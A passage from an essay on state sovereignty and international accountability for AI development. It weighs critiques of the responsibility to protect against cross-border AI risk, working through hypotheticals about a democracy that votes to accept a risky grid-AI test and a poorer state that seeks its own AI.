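Her later book *Globalization and Sovereignty* (2012) criticizes the responsibility to protect more directly. As Luban quotes it, the doctrine "opens a Pandora's box" of claims that invite self-serving interventions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reading Room* review of Luke Glanville's history of the doctrine describes a precedent for such unequal treatment, in which European powers increasingly claimed freedom from interference for their own nations while allowing humanitarian intervention outside Europe.

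Equal standing matters for AI because states have not yet agreed on what responsible development requires. If the leading states labelled a country irresponsible and excluded it from talks on safety rules, it would have to obey standards it had no part in writing. Its citizens could not change those standards by electing a different government.

This is a strong objection to any version of conditional sovereignty that makes a state's legal standing depend on its conduct. It is weaker against sovereignty as responsibility, which can give every state the same duties without taking away any state's vote. The New Lines Institute describes the responsibility to protect as a floor under global pluralism, so states may differ as much as they like above a shared minimum. Equality between states can also support a duty to other countries, because a government that exposes another country's people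 to a serious danger and refuses to discuss it is deciding for both countries. Cohen's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a careless state in negotiations, but not to excuse it from answering questions there.

### Cunliffe on answering to the wrong people

Cunliffe, a British political scientist, thinks the questions themselves do harm. His *Dangerous duties* (2010) replies to Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had interpreted the responsibility to protect as a legal duty of care. Cunliffe argues that once a state has to justify its authority to foreigners, its own people are no longer the only judges of what it does. The state becomes responsible *for* its people, as a parent is for a child, and less responsible *to* them. Ministers can then excuse an unpopular policy by citing what they owe the international community.

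He thinks the same thing happens in countries that intervene, because a government with duties to people everywhere can more easily override voters who oppose a war. He cites Tony Blair, who insisted that invading Iraq was right whatever the British public wanted. In a later essay for E-International Relations, *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Liberal Dystopianism*, Cunliffe says the doctrine "substitutes security for freedom", because under it a state earns legitimacy by protecting people effectively instead of by representing them.

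Governments sometimes use outsiders as an excuse. Many have blamed the International Monetary Fund for spending cuts they wanted to make anyway. But answering to foreigners can also help citizens. When the Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident after questions from Sweden, its own people learned of it too.

Accountability at home suffers most when ministers deal with other governments in private. A government could publish whatever it tells other states about its AI companies and ask parliament to approve any commitments, as several governments had to do for the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. Voters could then see what their government had promised and punish it for promising too much.

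Cunliffe's principle also undercuts his position when the danger crosses a border. He writes that unaccountable power is "ultimately irresponsible power". A government that hosts a dangerous laboratory has power over people abroad who can't vote it out, and by his standard that power is irresponsible unless they have some way to question it. Popular sovereignty explains why a government must answer to its voters, but it does not show that only voters may hold it to account.

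Cunliffe's other main objection is that no particular actor has to carry out the duty to protect. Following the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, he argues that people can claim a duty effectively only if they know who owes it. Since the responsibility to rescue people falls on the whole international community, strong states can choose when to act on it. This is a weakness in residual responsibility, but the outward duty clearly falls on the state where the laboratory stands. His objection applies only if that state fails and somebody else has to decide whether to act.

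### Moses on sovereignty as power

Moses doubts that duties of any kind can define sovereignty. In *Sovereignty as irresponsibility?* (2012), he separates *de jure* theories, which concern a ruler's rights and duties, from *de facto* theories, which concern who actually has the power to make the final decision. Sovereignty as responsibility is, in his view, a *de jure* theory. He criticises it from the *de facto* side, using Thomas Hobbes, Carl Schmitt and the American realist Hans Morgenthau, for whom unlimited power and decision are the essence of sovereign authority. On Moses's reading of Hobbes, a ruler who abuses his people until they rebel has been imprudent but has not broken a duty to them.

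Enforcement does not solve the problem. If the Security Council could compel a weak state to meet its responsibilities, on this view the Council would be the sovereign there, and nobody could compel the Council to meet its own responsibilities. Morgenthau accepted that the Council might rule weaker states in this way, but thought it unlikely because its permanent members had such different interests.

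Moses finds the neglect of power most obvious in the Commission's tests of right authority and reasonable prospects. The reasonable prospects test does support him, because it leaves the major powers with the freedom from outside control that the doctrine was supposed to end.

This shows that nobody can force a major power to do its duty, but the duty could still exist. Similarly, a country still owes its debts even if it can ignore them because no creditor can invade it. *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, an article in the *Florida Law Review*, lists several meanings of sovereignty, including a state's standing as a full member of a system of equals and its actual capacity. A theory about capacity does not refute a theory about standing.

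Power also depends partly on what other people accept. Suganami (2007), in *Understanding sovereignty through Kelsen/Schmitt*, describes sovereignty as a practice in which an authority keeps authorising itself and the rest mostly accept this, acquiesce in it, "or are made to do so". A president who loses an election may still command the strongest force in the country, but he usually leaves because soldiers and officials would stop treating him as president. The constitution therefore guides his conduct even though nobody stands above the army to enforce it.

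This kind of pressure is weaker between states. If a government hid AI accidents, other countries might stop sharing their own incident reports with it or letting its companies bid for contracts. The United States and China could accept those losses if they thought their lead in AI was at stake. They are more likely to comply with a norm that is easy to follow, such as giving prompt warnings, than with a limit that might let a rival overtake them.

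### A democracy that votes to accept the risk

In a hypothetical democracy of 10 million people, a leading AI company wants to test an agent that runs electricity grids. The national grid is connected to those of three neighbours with a combined population of 40 million. The government's experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the test will cause a long winter blackout across all four countries and kill tens of thousands of people. After a year of public hearings, 60% of voters approve the test because they want cheaper and cleaner electricity. The neighbours' parliaments vote against it. They would like the company to cancel the test, and at minimum they want a hearing, immediate warning of any fault, and equipment that can cut the connections within seconds.

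A Walzerian would first rule out an attack. Foreigners normally have to presume that a government fits its people, and here a free vote has confirmed that this one does. *Just and Unjust Wars* allows a threatened state to strike first only if, among other conditions, the enemy shows an intent to injure it, and nobody here intends any injury. The neighbours could argue with the country or threaten to stop buying its electricity, but they could not demand that it give up referendums.

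However, a Walzerian should not conclude that the vote settles the matter for neighbouring countries. They are also political communities, and their parliaments have made their own choice. Walzer compares a community's rights to an individual's, since both mark out an area in which others may not interfere. A family's right to decide how to heat its house does not extend to setting the fire risk for the house next door.

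A trustee theorist would ask who took part in the debate. Four-fifths of the people at risk had no vote, so the hearings were incomplete if nobody put their case and the government never answered it. Benvenisti would require a hearing and reasons, and would probably require the isolating equipment if it was cheap. Luban would want all four countries to manage the risk together, even if that left the host somewhat worse off. He notes that the emerging right to democratic governance described by the lawyer Thomas Franck in 1992 was a right to multi-party elections, not a right of majorities to violate international law. For a trustee theorist, the vote is a good reason to let the project go ahead, but it doesn't excuse the government from considering the neighbours. A government that heard them properly and took the cheap precautions could meet its duty under Benvenisti's theory even if it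 refused to cancel.

A defender of the 2001 report would also oppose force. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty required serious harm that was already occurring or "imminently likely to occur", and a 1 in 10,000 chance is far below that threshold. An invasion would also override the decision of the host country's voters in order to protect them, which is the paternalism Cunliffe fears. The defender would still expect the government to account for the test through the UN, and might suggest that other states help make it safer.

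The host would keep a good deal of discretion under any of these views. It must take reasonable measures against serious harm abroad, but these need not be the ones its neighbours prefer. It could license the company or make it insure against damage in other countries, and it could use public or private inspectors. But it could not reasonably keep faults secret, refuse to assess the risk or refuse to hear its neighbours.

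Self-determination also gives the host a good reason to keep the risk within its borders. Its voters can accept a risk for themselves, so the company could first run the agent on a part of the grid with no foreign connections. That would give the voters most of what they wanted without exposing people who had no vote. If the company could not separate the grids, it would be fair to ask whether the host's voters would accept the same risk from a neighbour's project, and they should not impose it if they would refuse it themselves.

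Austria and the Czech Republic had a similar dispute over nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening their country's first nuclear power plant. In 2000, when the Czech plant at Temelín was starting up, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. The Czech government kept the plant, which many Austrians wanted closed, but in talks mediated by the European Commission it agreed to exchange safety information and have the plant's risks reviewed. Austria may have won these concessions because the Czech Republic was applying to join the European Union and Austria, as a member, could have blocked its entry. Neighbours without such influence would depend much more on the host country's willingness to listen.

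### A poorer state that needs AI

Some states believe they need advanced AI to govern themselves. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, quote India's determination to have "our own sovereign AI" and a French government commission's warning that falling behind means one-way dependence on other countries. They add that India may not be able to achieve this. Nvidia, the American chip company, regards its own products as integral to sovereign AI, so a country that builds its own model may still depend on foreign chips.

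Suppose a poor country with very few doctors wants AI to read medical scans and advise farmers. Its claim to these benefits is stronger than a leading developer's claim to a slightly better product, because a reliable diagnosis is worth more to people who would otherwise get none. It also has a strong claim to some control over the technology. If its hospitals relied on a foreign model, a foreign government could cut off their access, and the poor country's voters could do nothing about it. Walzer thinks even economically dependent states can greatly change the terms of their dependence through their own political decisions, but this is much harder if another government can switch off their hospitals' software.

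Neither claim gives the country a greater right to endanger foreigners, since an accident at a poor laboratory would be no less deadly. The country may be able to meet many of its needs without a new frontier model. Its health ministry, for example, could adapt an existing model whose weights are public. If the government wanted to train a frontier model, it should explain why existing ones would not do. The leading developers should have to give the same explanation, and they would often find it harder to show an urgent need. They could reply that their next model might help cure diseases everywhere, which is a good argument if people in poor countries would be able to use the cures.

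The poorer country may also have few people who can test a model or inspect a laboratory. The law on preventing cross-border harm takes account of what a state can afford, so the country might meet its legal duty and still leave people in other countries less safe. Richer states would do better to lend it experts and testing equipment than to accept the extra danger or forbid the work.

Foreigners might doubt that the government really wants AI for its hospitals, because the technology can also help officials watch the population. Walzer's presumption would rule out invading because of that suspicion, but it would not require foreigners to sell the government chips.

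A leading state that asks a poorer one not to train frontier models may be asking it to stay dependent permanently. The request would be reasonable if the leading state accepted the same limit and guaranteed access to existing models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain over civilian nuclear technology. Without guaranteed access, the poorer state could reject the limit and still accept every duty to test its models and warn its neighbours.
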